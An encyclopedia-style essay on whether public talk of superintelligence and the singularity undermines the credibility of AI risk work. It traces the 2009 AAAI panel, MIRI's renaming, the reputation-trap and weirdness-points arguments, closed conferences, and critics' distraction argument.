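# Does public talk of superintelligence and the singularity harm the credibility of AI risk work?

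## What is disputed, and where the dispute began

People who study the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about how openly they should discuss its most extreme possible outcomes. They disagree mostly about two ideas. Superintelligence is an AI system that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual task, and the singularity is the point at which machine intelligence changes the world so fast that people can no longer predict what comes next. Some fear that public talk of either one damages the credibility of AI risk work, meaning research, policy and advocacy aimed at preventing catastrophe from advanced AI. Others think silence does more harm. Credibility here means a given audience's readiness to treat a speaker or a field as a reliable source. The dispute goes back at least to 2009, when a panel of prominent AI researchers discussed the subject and suggested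 telling the public that such outcomes were unlikely.

### The terms

Superintelligence is a higher bar than artificial general intelligence (AGI), which commonly and loosely means an AI system that matches human ability across most intellectual tasks. Definitions vary widely. A strict one requires performance at or above the 90th percentile of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks, a standard hardly any single person would meet.

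The best-known argument that machines smarter than people would lead to runaway improvement comes from the British statistician I. J. Good (1965). He imagined an "ultraintelligent" machine, one that far surpasses any person in every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, it could design better machines than people can, its successors could do the same, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this the "intelligence explosion". He thought the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Muehlhauser (2012) traces the idea further back, quoting Alan Turing's 1951 expectation that machines would outstrip human powers soon after they began to think, and finding a first version of the explosion in a 1959 text by Good.

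Those steps imply that the machines would keep improving, but they don't establish how fast. An explosion also requires each generation to find the next improvement quickly, even if improvements get harder to find once the easy ones run out. Much of the technical doubt about the idea concerns this missing premise. People also now use "intelligence explosion" more loosely. MacAskill and Moorhouse kept Good's phrase in the title of *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), but they expect that once AI can meaningfully stand in for human researchers, something like a century's worth of progress will happen in a decade, even without AI systems that improve their own software.

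Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction novelist, popularized the term "singularity". In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He defined the singularity as a point where our existing models have to be discarded. AI was one of four routes he described. Large computer networks might also "wake up", people might merge closely with their computers, or biologists might improve the human brain. He noted that the mathematician John von Neumann had spoken of an approaching "singularity" in the 1950s, though von Neumann seemed to mean ordinary technical progress speeding up.

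People often say "singularity" when they mean the intelligence explosion, which Good described as a process in machine design. Strictly, the singularity Vinge described is a limit on what anyone can foresee.

### How "singularity" came to suggest prophecy

Good and Vinge both acknowledged that their ideas were close to science fiction. Good found it curious that hardly anyone made his point outside the genre, and added that science fiction sometimes deserves to be taken seriously. Vinge thought science fiction writers had perhaps felt the singularity first, because their attempts to extrapolate kept running into an "opaque wall across the future". Another writer had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making thirty-year forecasts for thirty years, so Vinge gave specific dates, saying he would be surprised if the singularity came before 2005 or after 2030.

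The inventor and author Ray Kurzweil then brought a more optimistic version of the idea to a far larger audience. In *So what is the singularity?*, Kurzweil (2005) wrote that non-biological intelligence would match the range and subtlety of human intelligence within a quarter of a century and then far exceed it. He hoped this would bring much longer lives and great wealth. His prediction resembles a religious prophecy, since it sets a date for the transformation of humankind and offers survivors something close to immortality. Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher who was then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a leading scientific society in the field, saw the resemblance. "Technologists are replacing religion," he told The New York Times in *Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man* (2009), and he compared their ideas to the Rapture, the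 Christian belief that the faithful will rise to heaven at the end of the age. Two years later, a writer for TIME (2011) described cyborgs, uploaded minds and the annihilation of humanity, and then had to assure readers that none of this was science fiction, any more than a weather forecast is.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and two co-founders set up the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000, and it came to work on the dangers that Good's argument implied. Its staff tried to avoid prophecy, and in an outline of its views the institute said that it did not know exactly when an intelligence explosion would occur and that it was interested in "rational analyses of AI risks, not storytelling". Its name made it harder to keep that distance. In a post titled *Suggest alternate names for the "Singularity Institute"*, the writer described a friend in Britain who never used the word "singularity"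 when discussing AI risk, because people he knew thought the Kurzweil version "a bit mental". The writer wondered whether the word was keeping away the people the institute most wanted to reach.

In January 2013 the institute became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. MIRI (2013) gave a commercial reason for the change. Singularity University, a separate organisation that ran courses on coming technologies, had acquired the institute's annual conference, and the institute had agreed to change its name to avoid confusion. MIRI's *March Newsletter* (2013) added that, in its market research, researchers had said they could feel awkward working for an organisation whose name sounded too narrow or partisan. *The Singularity Wars*, an account of the deal, concluded that it was time to stop using the word "singularity" altogether. This suggests but does not show that the word lost the institute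 support among scientists, because the deal would have forced a new name anyway and the institute itself reported what the researchers had said.

### Whose credibility, with whom, and what kind of restraint

A claim that talk of superintelligence "harms credibility" needs to specify whose credibility. It may be the speaker's, as with an institute that a computer scientist hesitates to join. It may be that of AI risk work in general, if a careful researcher is trusted less because of somebody else's flamboyant forecast. Or it may be that of AI research as a whole. Horvitz (2014), in *Reflections and Framing*, raised this last concern when he asked whether anxiety about losing control of machines, which some consider premature or mistaken, might slow or even shut down valuable research. These interests can conflict, since a warning that turns the public against AI laboratories would hurt AI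 research but might greatly improve the standing of the people who gave it.

The audience matters just as much. Barbara Grosz, a Harvard computer scientist, told fellow researchers in *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (2015) that non-experts include the media, politicians, scientists in other fields and the lay public, and that each group brings its own understanding of the world to the subject. A phrase that puts off a computer science department may persuade a magazine to print the story, and neither reaction is much help in predicting a legislator's.

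"Limiting discussion" can mean several things. At one extreme, it means never raising the subject in public. It can also mean holding the discussion in closed meetings and publishing only the conclusions. Another option is to use milder words, as the institute did in a small way when it changed its name but kept its subject. People can also leave out dates, as the institute did while still talking about an intelligence explosion. An argument against silence is not an argument against leaving out dates, and showing that failed forecasts embarrass a field does not show that its members should meet in private.

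### The AAAI panel of 2008–2009

Horvitz commissioned the Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures in 2008 and chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell University. AAAI lists twenty-five members, including the two chairs. They included Grosz, Margaret Boden, Tom Mitchell, Andrew Ng and Sebastian Thrun, who had all made their names in AI. The panel split into three groups. David McAllester led the group on the pace of progress, public concerns and control, Milind Tambe led the group on disruptive advances and their timing, and David Waltz led the group on ethical and legal questions. The panel's charge, which cited Good and Vinge, was to address both the myths and the "potential realities" behind public anxiety.

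Horvitz told The New York Times that the field would eventually have to make some sort of statement, given "the rising voice of the technorati" and of people worried about intelligent machines. So by 2009, popular talk of the singularity had already prompted twenty-five scientists to respond.

After several months of email and telephone calls, the members met privately at Asilomar, on the Californian coast, on 21 and 22 February 2009 (the newspaper gave the date as 25 February). The site was chosen to recall the 1975 meeting at which molecular biologists discussed the hazards of recombinant DNA, the splicing of genes between organisms. Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, said they had hoped for a report as crisp and readable for the public as the biologists' had been. They thought the meetings were otherwise different, because the biologists had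 faced urgent decisions after a moratorium on experiments, whereas AI researchers openly described their field's pace as somewhat disappointing.

Six members presented highlights in an hour-long session at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence on 15 July 2009, according to the programme entry, *AAAI Study on Long-Term AI Futures*. The newspaper story followed ten days later, and the chairs' interim report in August.

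McAllester's group had dealt with the singularity. The chairs reported "overall skepticism about the prospect of an intelligence explosion", about a "coming singularity", and about a large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems. The group suggested outreach to people and organisations about "the low likelihood of the radical outcomes" and "sharing the rationale for the overall comfort of scientists in this realm". It wanted to educate outsiders about AI's promise and turn attention back to "actionable, shorter-term challenges". The chairs also reported agreement that more research on verifying the behaviour of complex systems would be valuable. Some panellists went further and recommended work to define "intelligence explosion" better, classify its possible forms and better assess how likely they were.

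The panel advised talking about the subject more, and reassuringly. According to the chairs' account, nobody proposed dropping it. But the recommendations are hard to reconcile. If researchers had yet to define the idea properly, they had little basis for telling the public how improbable it was. One can argue in the panel's defence that experts often judge a vague idea implausible before anyone has made it precise, and are often right. In that case, the judgement depends entirely on the reasons behind it, which the group had offered to share.

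### The responses

The earliest reactions came within a week of the newspaper story. Wallach and Allen (2009), who had just published a book on building moral judgement into machines, remarked in *More on the AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* that no member of the machine ethics community had been there. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow, who knew several of the panellists, wrote in *The Singularity* (2009) that the story read a bit like bad science fiction, and he doubted that machines would ever think as people do. He had also talked to McAllester, who chaired the group whose "overall skepticism" the interim report would describe a few weeks later. Yet McAllester believed that the singularity would definitely happen. He wouldn't commit to a date but said it could come within a couple of decades, through an "AI chain reaction" in which a computer repeatedly builds a better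 version of itself.

Paul Berg, who had organised the 1975 meeting, told the newspaper that scientists should engage the public before opposition hardens. He said that once the sides become entrenched, as they had over genetically modified food, people talk past each other.

People who worried about AI risk found the interim report and looked for the promised rationale, but complained that they could find nothing the panel had published to justify its comfort. One of them wrote to McAllester asking whether there had been any progress in sharing it. He answered that many people had supported the wording, but that he personally would not dismiss a chain reaction in the next few decades and was trying as hard as he could to bring one about. The final report had still not appeared when Horvitz and Selman (2012) reprinted the interim one in the scholarly collection *Singularity Hypotheses*. AAAI's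 page on the panel has the chairs' report, some conference slides and a link to the newspaper story.

The reprint carried two published comments. Itamar Arel, a machine learning researcher, thought the report reflected his field's disappointment at not having had its breakthrough, and warned that dismissing such scenarios could prove a historic mistake. Vinge was much more relaxed. He agreed with the panel on some points, such as the importance of better tools for collaboration, and did not contest its scepticism. He wrote that the singularity differs from climate change because talk about it is only partly about avoiding disaster. "No one need cry in the wilderness for help on this," he wrote, since more and more people would join in, mostly for happy reasons. Vinge had listed human extinction among the possibilities in 1993, but in this comment he saw no need for a campaign of warning and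 no harm in the talk.

Six years later, Horvitz and another panellist, Tom Dietterich, published a reason for the panel's doubt. In *Rise of Concerns About AI* (Dietterich and Horvitz, 2015), they wrote that an intelligence explosion runs counter to what is known about computational complexity, the study of how much time and memory even the best program needs to solve a problem. They conceded that nobody had explored the question deeply in formal work, and that self-improving systems might still make significant jumps. Their argument has some force against unlimited growth, but it doesn't settle how far above human ability the limits lie, which is what matters for the danger. They also called for an open, two-way channel between computer scientists and the public.

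In *Intelligence Explosion*, a set of slides from about 2014, Selman recalled that the warnings in 2009 had come from outside AI and that panellists had felt them to be "too alarmist". He added that a good fraction of AI researchers had since changed their minds. His recollection suggests that the panellists were reacting partly to who gave the warnings, as well as to what was said. We can't tell from it how much the source mattered, because in 2009 the outsiders were also making the boldest claims.

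### The positions

Some people who take AI risk seriously favour restraint in public talk of superintelligence, because they expect wild-sounding claims to discredit sober ones and early false alarms to make people less likely to trust a later warning. Critics of the whole subject call such talk hype, meaning claims about a technology's power or imminence that go beyond the evidence. Many of them also make the distraction argument, which is that attention to existential risk (the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, severe loss of humanity's prospects) draws concern or money away from harms AI does now. Defenders of open debate reply that people reason badly about things they may not say aloud, and that audiences come to trust those who speak plainly. People who agree on speaking up disagree about whether to warn bluntly of extinction or begin with familiar harms such as fraud and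 lost jobs. These disputes rest on factual disagreements about how the public, scientists and policymakers respond to such warnings, and about what happens to the people who gave them when a predicted date passes.

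## The case for restraint, made by people who take the risk seriously

People who argue for restraint point out that few outsiders can assess an argument about self-improving software on its merits, so they judge it by who else makes it and what it reminds them of. Superintelligence reminds them of films and of Kurzweil's promises, and they may mistake a sober researcher who brings it up for another enthusiast. This hurts her colleagues too. If one of them later applies for money to study software verification, a reviewer may remember the talk of human extinction and prefer another applicant. On this view, each dramatic statement makes the whole field lose trust, funding and allies, while the person who made it bears only a small share of the loss.

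These steps are plausible, and supporters can point to nanotechnology and cryonics, whose early popularisers may have scared scientists off. But the argument also depends on audiences associating superintelligence with more respectable people if careful people said less about it. The opposite could happen, because novelists and futurists would go on talking, and anyone who heard about superintelligence only from them would have more reason to dismiss it.

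### The reputation trap

A field's standing can fall so low that arguing no longer helps. The philosopher of science Huw Price (2015) called this a "reputation trap" in *My Dinner with Andrea*, an essay on cold fusion. Cold fusion, which Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons made famous in 1989, is the claim that nuclear reactions like those in the sun can take place near room temperature. Other laboratories failed to reproduce their results, and most physicists gave up on the idea. Price thought that scientists then stopped looking at new evidence because anyone who took the subject seriously risked their own standing. Respectable researchers kept away, and those already working on it had so little standing that nobody listened to them. Two Swedish physicists who proposed a mechanism reported that a journal's editors had refused to send their paper out for review.

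He also thought the reasoning had become circular. Scientists ignored reports of successful replications because they considered cold fusion pseudoscience, and they considered it pseudoscience because replications had failed twenty-five years earlier.

This looks like a strong reason for people who work on AI risk to be cautious, since a field that falls into the trap may not be able to argue its way out. Yet Price came to nearly the opposite conclusion. In spring 2012 he was planning the Cambridge Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) with the astronomer Martin Rees and the investor Jaan Tallinn. Price (2022) recalls in *Risk and Scientific Reputation* that he told Rees people regarded some of the issues they hoped to study as "a bit flakey". Rees agreed, and said this was why the project was important. They decided that the centre should act as a "reputational counterweight",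 using the names of Cambridge and its distinguished supporters to make the study of neglected risks more respectable.

Price reasoned that scientists lose some time and money if they investigate a danger that turns out to be imaginary, but the loss could be enormous if they wrongly dismiss a real one. He suggested the slogan "High stakes/low bar" for the principle that a possible disaster needs to be very improbable before anyone can safely ignore it. He also wanted scientists to stop using words such as "crank" and "pseudoscience", which he said attack a person's reputation rather than their argument. None of this is a reason for researchers to stay silent. A reputation trap lasts because people with good reputations avoid the subject, so restraint among respectable researchers would help to keep it in place.

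One objection is that a bad reputation may be deserved. *Cold fusion back in the spotlight (courtesy of Templeton)*, a 2015 reply on the blog *Why Evolution Is True*, pointed out that nobody had detected the gamma rays that cold fusion ought to produce. Price had also bet that two developers, the Italian engineer Andrea Rossi and the company Brillouin Energy, had something real. He lost in 2019, when three physicists judged that neither had shown enough evidence to make this more likely than not. According to Price, the judges were more open to his weaker claim that the subject deserved serious investigation. He had proposed that a 5% chance of being right was enough to justify investigating.

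Price acknowledges that most fringe proposals turn out to be wrong, so an idea's association with them is some evidence against it. But that evidence is weak, and a 95% chance that a warning of human extinction is mistaken would be little comfort. People who complain about a reputation trap can also help maintain one. Some of the critics who gave cold fusion less than a 5% chance of being real belonged to the Silicon Valley rationalist community, which overlapped heavily with early AI risk work. Price offered to introduce them to cold fusion researchers who lived nearby, but they showed no interest.

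### Weirdness points

While the philosopher worried about whole fields, Peter Hurford (2014), in *You have a set amount of "weirdness points". Spend them wisely*, gave advice to individuals who hold several odd opinions at once. He was writing for effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. Many gave away a large part of their income, and some were also vegans who worried about AI and planned to have their bodies frozen after death.

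Hurford argued that people are less likely to believe an idea that sounds absurd, even when the evidence for it is overwhelming, and less likely still when few others believe it. He also cited the halo effect, in which an impression of one trait affects impressions of the rest, so someone who seems weird in one respect will seem weird in others. The effect also works in reverse, so an ordinary-looking person can get a hearing for one strange belief. He concluded that people can be only so weird before they lose credibility, and should save their weirdness for whatever matters most. He advised them to dress conventionally and to argue for a less radical policy when it would do almost as much good.

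For AI, Hurford suggested that effective altruism might separate its causes, leaving AI risk to MIRI and saying little about it on, for instance, 80,000 Hours, which gives careers advice. Readers who came for help choosing a charitable career would then not have to accept claims about superintelligence as well. He said that he was sceptical of this advice himself, did not think the evidence was "all that strong", and wanted market research on how odd people found each belief.

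The weakest part of Hurford's title is the word "set". He added a note that social psychologists already had a similar concept, "idiosyncrasy credits", but in their version people can also earn credit by being useful to a group. A computer scientist with a famous textbook can say things about extinction that a student can't. If credit can grow, it may be sensible to build a reputation first and then use it, which is roughly what CSER set out to do with Cambridge's reputation.

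In *The economy of weirdness*, Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI, worked through several models of how odd views affect a person's standing. In one of them, such views divide an audience. If you call for abolishing the minimum wage, some people will like you more and others less. Adding more free-market proposals then does little more harm to your standing, because the people who objected have already left and those who remain are likely to approve. Which model fits depends on what a speaker needs. A campaigner seeking a legislative majority has to avoid putting people off, whereas an institute looking for a dozen devoted researchers can succeed even if it repels nearly everyone else.

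The idea of weirdness points can also hurt people. One effective altruist, commenting on Hurford's post, said that others had always thought them odd and that they had taken comfort in having goals that did not depend on being liked. The idea took away that comfort, because every strange thing they did now seemed to damage the movement. They feared that people who stand out for reasons they can't control, such as an unusual appearance, would conclude that just being present did harm. The commenter still thought the concept was useful for people who go into policy or other very public work.

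### The fear that the public will believe it

Price and Hurford worried that audiences would dismiss a strange idea, but others have worried about what happens when an audience accepts it. In July 2011 a member of LessWrong, a forum on reasoning that hosted many early discussions of AI risk, asked in *Self-improving AGI* whether "a confrontational or a secretive approach" was better. The poster thought open talk did no harm for the moment because outsiders considered the whole thing science fiction. But as robots improved, people would begin to see that the danger was real and might turn on anyone trying to build safe AGI, perhaps violently. The poster preferred public apathy to public hostility and wanted to reconsider open discussion in "perhaps a decade or so".

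This plan went much further than choosing milder words. The poster favoured a "semi-covert" international project modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory. Its members would not say that their system could improve itself, and would pretend that it was roughly as intelligent as a person. The poster argued that the public would never agree to such a machine, so there was no point in asking. The proposal fits poorly with the rest of the case for restraint, because the poster wanted to deny people any say in an unfamiliar idea, whereas Hurford wanted them to listen to it more readily.

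Most readers were unimpressed, and the poster complained that the essay's score kept hovering just above zero. One reply made three points against secrecy:

- Programmers find more of the errors in a piece of code when more of them can look at it, which is why cryptographers distrust systems whose designs are unpublished.
- A secret team that discovers a dangerous line of research is less likely to warn the others.
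- If the public gets even an inkling that a project has lied about what it is building, people will trust its later claims less.

The last and most general objection applies to anyone who hides an opinion to protect their credibility. The respondent added that the poster would now be a liability to any AGI project, even an honest one, since outsiders could read the essay and doubt that the project was as open as it seemed. The poster agreed about the danger, and said that if a team member leaked the truth the backlash would be "absolutely fatal". Concealment therefore has to work every time, and the two were discussing it on a public website. Choosing not to raise a subject carries less of this risk, but the difference can be hard to see from outside. A researcher who calls her work "robustness" while privately expecting human extinction may only be choosing words that suit her audience,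 but a journalist who finds her old posts could still make it look like deceit.

In *Opening Pandora's box* (2015), the futurist David Wood replied to a growing worry that talk of an AI apocalypse would turn people against all AGI research. Governments might panic and shut it down, or self-appointed defenders of humanity might attack the researchers, as a group does in the film *Transcendence*. Wood pointed out that such attacks had happened in real life. Ted Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", killed three people and injured 23 in a campaign against modern technology, and in 2011 a Mexican group bombed a nanotechnology research centre.

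Wood still thought silence was the wrong response. He argued that people criticise religious doctrines they think harmful, even though the criticism may inflame extremists. He proposed introducing the subject vividly through novels and films, which he accepted would involve some exaggeration, and following up with calmer analysis in reviews and articles. But many more people will see the films than read the analysis, and Wood gave no reason to think the analysis would reach the people who saw the films.

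Violence against researchers would be terrible whatever one thinks of AI, but people who share the concern about risk can reasonably disagree about whether to fear political opposition to AGI research. Wood wanted the research to continue because he expected great benefits as well as dangers. Someone who thinks it should slow down might be glad if warnings made it less popular.

### A new name and a closed conference

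The Singularity Institute's change of name is the best-documented case of an AI risk organisation holding back. The institute was worried about its reputation before a deal with Singularity University forced the change. In June 2012, six months before the deal, its director, Luke Muehlhauser, wrote *Suggest alternate names for the "Singularity Institute"*. He described a potential supporter who had sent the institute's summary of its work to an AI researcher and asked whether these people were serious. The researcher saw the word "singularity" and, apparently without reading further, sent back a critique of Kurzweil's curves of accelerating change, though the summary contained nothing about accelerating change. Even so, Muehlhauser wrote that the institute would almost certainly keep its name for at least another year.

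One reader said that a prestigious academic they knew had dismissed the institute because of its name alone. Another asked whether a better name would have made any difference, since many of the institute's other premises seemed more far-fetched than the singularity. The same question applies to any change of vocabulary, which may keep someone from dismissing the work at first sight but can't make the argument more convincing. The old name had advantages too. It attracted clever people who were comfortable with strange ideas, and the Singularity Summit, the annual conference that shared it, brought in much of the institute's revenue.

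The new name was deliberately bland. MIRI explained in a post that university departments and independent research organisations tend to have very general names, and gave the Santa Fe Institute as an example. In *The Singularity Wars*, Joshua Fox noticed that "machine intelligence" also avoided "artificial intelligence", a phrase that had been taboo in the software industry since the disappointments of the early 1990s. He had worked at a software company where people didn't use it even among themselves. But MIRI announced in the same post that its mission was still to ensure that "smarter-than-human intelligence" would benefit society.

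The *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* records that from 2013 the institute shifted effort from public outreach to mathematics, and that its relations with AI researchers improved while Muehlhauser was director. This fits the case for restraint, but it fits equally well with the idea that researchers respect mathematics. The institute also changed its name, work and management at about the same time, so nobody can say how much the name change contributed.

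The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, tried a more elaborate form of restraint at a conference it held in Puerto Rico from 2 to 5 January 2015. According to the institute's *AI conference* (2015), the organisers kept the media out and let nobody share another person's remarks without permission, to encourage candid discussion. They also did not announce the event until it was over, according to the LessWrong post *Slides online from "The Future of AI"*. The guests included Elon Musk, the three founders of the AI company DeepMind, and two members of the 2009 AAAI panel, Margaret Boden and Tom Dietterich.

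In private, they talked openly about superintelligence. The Future of Humanity Institute, a research group at Oxford, reported that its director, Nick Bostrom, gave a talk on the future of superintelligence safety research. A panel also discussed when AI would reach human level. One panellist, Dileep George of the AI company Vicarious, ruled out a solution to the fundamental problems within five years but thought one more likely than not in ten to twenty. His answer is public because he released his slides. Wood noted that the other panellists' answers were not on record.

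The open letter that followed was much milder. It said that AI might help to eradicate disease and poverty, and that researchers should learn how to gain such benefits "while avoiding potential pitfalls". More than 8,000 people eventually signed it. Two of its best-known supporters, the physicist Stephen Hawking and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, had warned much more bluntly elsewhere that creating AI would be the biggest event in human history and might also be the last.

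Supporters of restraint can reasonably claim this as a success. A private meeting let eminent people discuss a disreputable subject without having to defend every remark in the newspapers, and a cautious letter then gave them something they could all sign. The objection about hidden views is weak here, because most speakers published their slides and the organisers published the guest list. But Bostrom had published a widely read book on superintelligence the year before the letter, and Hawking and Musk had both issued public warnings. The moderate letter may have worked partly because these alarming statements had already got people's attention, which is roughly the sequence Wood recommended. The privacy also had a drawback, because outsiders never learned most of the panel's forecasts of when AI would reach a stated level of ability.

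### Success that comes too early

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, then CSER's executive director, was among those who welcomed the letter. In *The Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2015), he wrote that it came out of a "private conference" that had also drawn up research priorities. By 2023, prominent AI scientists and company heads had signed public warnings about extinction, and political leaders had promised to look into the matter. Ó hÉigeartaigh told his colleagues that their efforts might have been "too successful too soon".

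He worried about crying wolf, or losing an audience's trust through warnings that appear not to come true. He thought AI capable of threatening humanity was most likely more than ten years away, and perhaps more than twenty or thirty, though he couldn't rule out something sooner. News coverage had given the people he spoke to the impression that it was close. He asked them to imagine 2028. AI has brought many benefits and some of the harms that its present-day critics predicted, but nothing close to a catastrophe, and the alarm of 2023 has begun to look silly. People remember it much like *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 report on the exhaustion of the world's resources that became known for failed predictions. Meanwhile the real danger is only beginning, but the politicians whose help is most needed risked their reputations on the first warning and don't want to be embarrassed again.

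He thought it might well prove necessary to have started the campaign so early, and he did not call it a mistake. Most of his suggestions were about how to conduct it. He wanted campaigners to say plainly that nobody knows when such AI will arrive and that it may take much longer than a decade. They should then explain that the work has to start anyway because such AI could come sooner, some choices made now will have lasting effects, and the problems will take a long time to solve. He advised them not to gloat over winning the public debate, because they might lose it again in five years. He also warned them not to take the famous signatures as a sign of consensus, since he suspected that most AI researchers still did not regard the danger as serious and imminent.

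He also wanted campaigners to stop antagonising the researchers who study the harms AI already does. Those researchers might seem to have been right all along, and both groups had reason to support outside evaluation of AI systems, licensing and legal liability. Finally, he wanted campaigners to plan for the embarrassment of politicians who had spoken publicly about the risk.

The first reader to reply found the 2028 scenario psychologically implausible. If AI keeps improving, people will see impressive new systems every year and expect more, so they are unlikely to look back on the warnings as foolish. Ó hÉigeartaigh called this a strong counter-argument and thought it plausible or even likely. Another reader disagreed, arguing that people who benefit from AI every day will come to think of it as harmless and accuse the "doomers" of having slowed down something wonderful. A third expected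 wider use to cause enough visible harm to keep people uneasy, and mentioned a chatbot that had apparently played a part in a suicide. All three accepted that AI would go on improving, but they disagreed about whether the public would see that improvement as a sign of danger.

Much of the advice is useful whoever is right about that. A campaigner who admits she doesn't know the date has less to retract later, and can still talk freely about superintelligence. But the wording Ó hÉigeartaigh recommended matched his own expectations. A colleague who believed dangerous AI was five years away would have to hide her view to tell the public that it was quite likely more than a decade away. She would then run the same risk of exposure as the LessWrong poster's secret project.

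## The critics' case: hype, distorted expectations and neglected present harms

Ó hÉigeartaigh asked campaigners to stop antagonising the researchers who study the harms AI already does. Many of those researchers would prefer the campaigners to stop talking about extinction. They mostly doubt that superintelligence is coming soon, or at all, and have no wish to protect the standing of people who warn about it. While supporters of restraint worry that people will dismiss the warnings, these critics tend to worry that politicians and journalists already believe them too readily.

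Even if critics are right that a warning is mistaken or harmful, that doesn't show that it reduces anyone's credibility, because people trust many false claims.

### Distraction

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research group, published a one-sentence statement, signed by some of the field's best-known scientists, that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Within weeks the journal Nature ran an editorial urging people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday "when AI poses risks today". Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, summarise the editors' two main reasons. The editors argued that talk of doomsday encourages countries to race to build AI, which attracts investment to AI companies and weakens calls for regulation. They also argued that it lets a small group of executives and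 technologists dominate the discussion. Price and Connelly (2023) replied in *Nature and the Machines* that the editors had not considered the consequences of being wrong.

Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), of the Oxford Internet Institute, had made the complaint a little earlier, when Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind today's AI, began to speak publicly about its dangers. They wrote that people should notice when "sci-fi is dressed up as science" and attend to problems that already exist.

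*The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, by three Montréal academics and a Google vice president (Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues), developed the argument more fully. A government can pass only so many laws in a year, academics can study only so many dangers, and funders have to choose what to support. People also copy one another in deciding what to attend to, so one dramatic subject can take over public discussion. Richards and colleagues argued that if extinction becomes a global priority, it will take time and money from problems such as surveillance, biased decision-making systems and the effect of AI on workers. They compared the risk of extinction from AI with that of an asteroid strike, which has happened before and could happen again, but which society spends little on preventing because it is improbable and other problems are more pressing.

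The critics also thought that rules written with superintelligence in mind could get in the way of rules needed now. For example, limits on the open release of AI models might make it harder for an uncontrollable system to emerge, but they could also hamper efforts to make AI more transparent or prevent monopolies.

Someone may answer that even a tiny chance of extinction deserves priority because extinction would be so bad. Richards and colleagues compared this to Pascal's wager, the argument that we should believe in God because hell would be infinitely bad. If we multiply harm by probability to judge importance, an infinite harm outweighs any finite one, however unlikely it is. They are right that this would end any sensible discussion. But people who worry about extinction don't need to assume infinite harm. A 1% chance of eight billion deaths is an expected loss of 80 million lives,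 which is finite but still enormous. The dispute is then about whether the chance is anywhere near 1%. Richards and colleagues thought extinction by a rogue superintelligence extremely unlikely, because such a system would need people to run power stations and make chips until the whole economy ran without them, and people would have many opportunities to intervene before then.

They objected to making extinction risk a global priority, which is a milder position than their title suggests. They accepted that extinction was possible, wanted some research on it to continue, and granted that talk of rogue superintelligence at least gets policymakers to notice AI safety.

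Swoboda and colleagues set out the distraction argument as two premises and a conclusion:

1. Talk of existential risk from AI has four effects. It increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy discussions while they argue for self-regulation, lets AI companies steer public discussion towards future risks, and leads politicians to focus their proposals on future AI.
2. If it has these effects, it distracts from the harms AI does today.
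3. Therefore it distracts from the harms AI does today.

The first premise is empirical, so its defenders have to show both that each effect occurs and that talk of extinction causes it. Swoboda and colleagues found little evidence of this. Funding for generative AI had grown nearly eightfold from 2022 to reach $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the funding and the alarm. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on current problems such as deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk, which we would not expect if talk of extinction had distracted him from present harms. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and job losses. Swoboda and colleagues also cited an earlier analysis which found that public interest in AI ethics had held steady or grown, judging by Google searches.

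The second premise assumes that attention to one danger comes at the expense of another. Sometimes it does. Swoboda and colleagues accept that someone worried about bias may want to spend money on cleaning up training data, which someone worried about extinction may think useless. But the two kinds of work can also help each other. Brauner and Chan argued in TIME (*AI Poses Doomsday Risks*) that solving AI's current problems could help to prevent extinction. Richards and colleagues agreed that work on present harms could reduce the long-term danger, and argued that this did not require making extinction a global priority.

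This evidence weakens the distraction argument without refuting it. Interest in AI ethics held steady, but it might have grown faster if nobody had mentioned extinction, and the actions of one governor and one president are a small sample. Risto Uuk, who co-wrote the paper, also works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risk of extinction. Researchers have tested the argument more directly in experiments, by showing people warnings of extinction and measuring their concern about present harms.

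The distraction argument is also poor evidence that the warnings damage credibility, because warnings can distract only people who take them seriously. If they have drawn politicians away from present harms, AI risk work has plenty of credibility with politicians. It may still lose the trust of people who study those harms. Timnit Gebru, an AI researcher and prominent critic, describes the talk of extinction as a diversion by people who invest heavily in AI companies. She questions the credibility of anyone who switches from praising AI to warning about it.

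### When "if" turns into "then"

The complaint about wasted attention is older than the public argument over AI. In *If and Then*, the philosopher of science Nordmann (2007) directed it at ethicists who debated immortality and mind-reading machines as though these were on their way. He objected to arguments that start with a possibility, derive a consequence that demands attention now, and lose the "if" along the way. He gave the example of research on ageing. It is reasonable to say that if we could make people immortal, we would have to ask whether withholding the treatment was like murder, but it is a trick to conclude that anyone who doubts the research today is an accomplice to murder. He thought such tricks did damage because ethical concern is "a scarce resource", and people who devote it to incredible futures neglect what laboratories are doing now.

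He contrasted this with global warming, where politicians and the public first satisfied themselves that the trend was real and then looked for ways to slow it.

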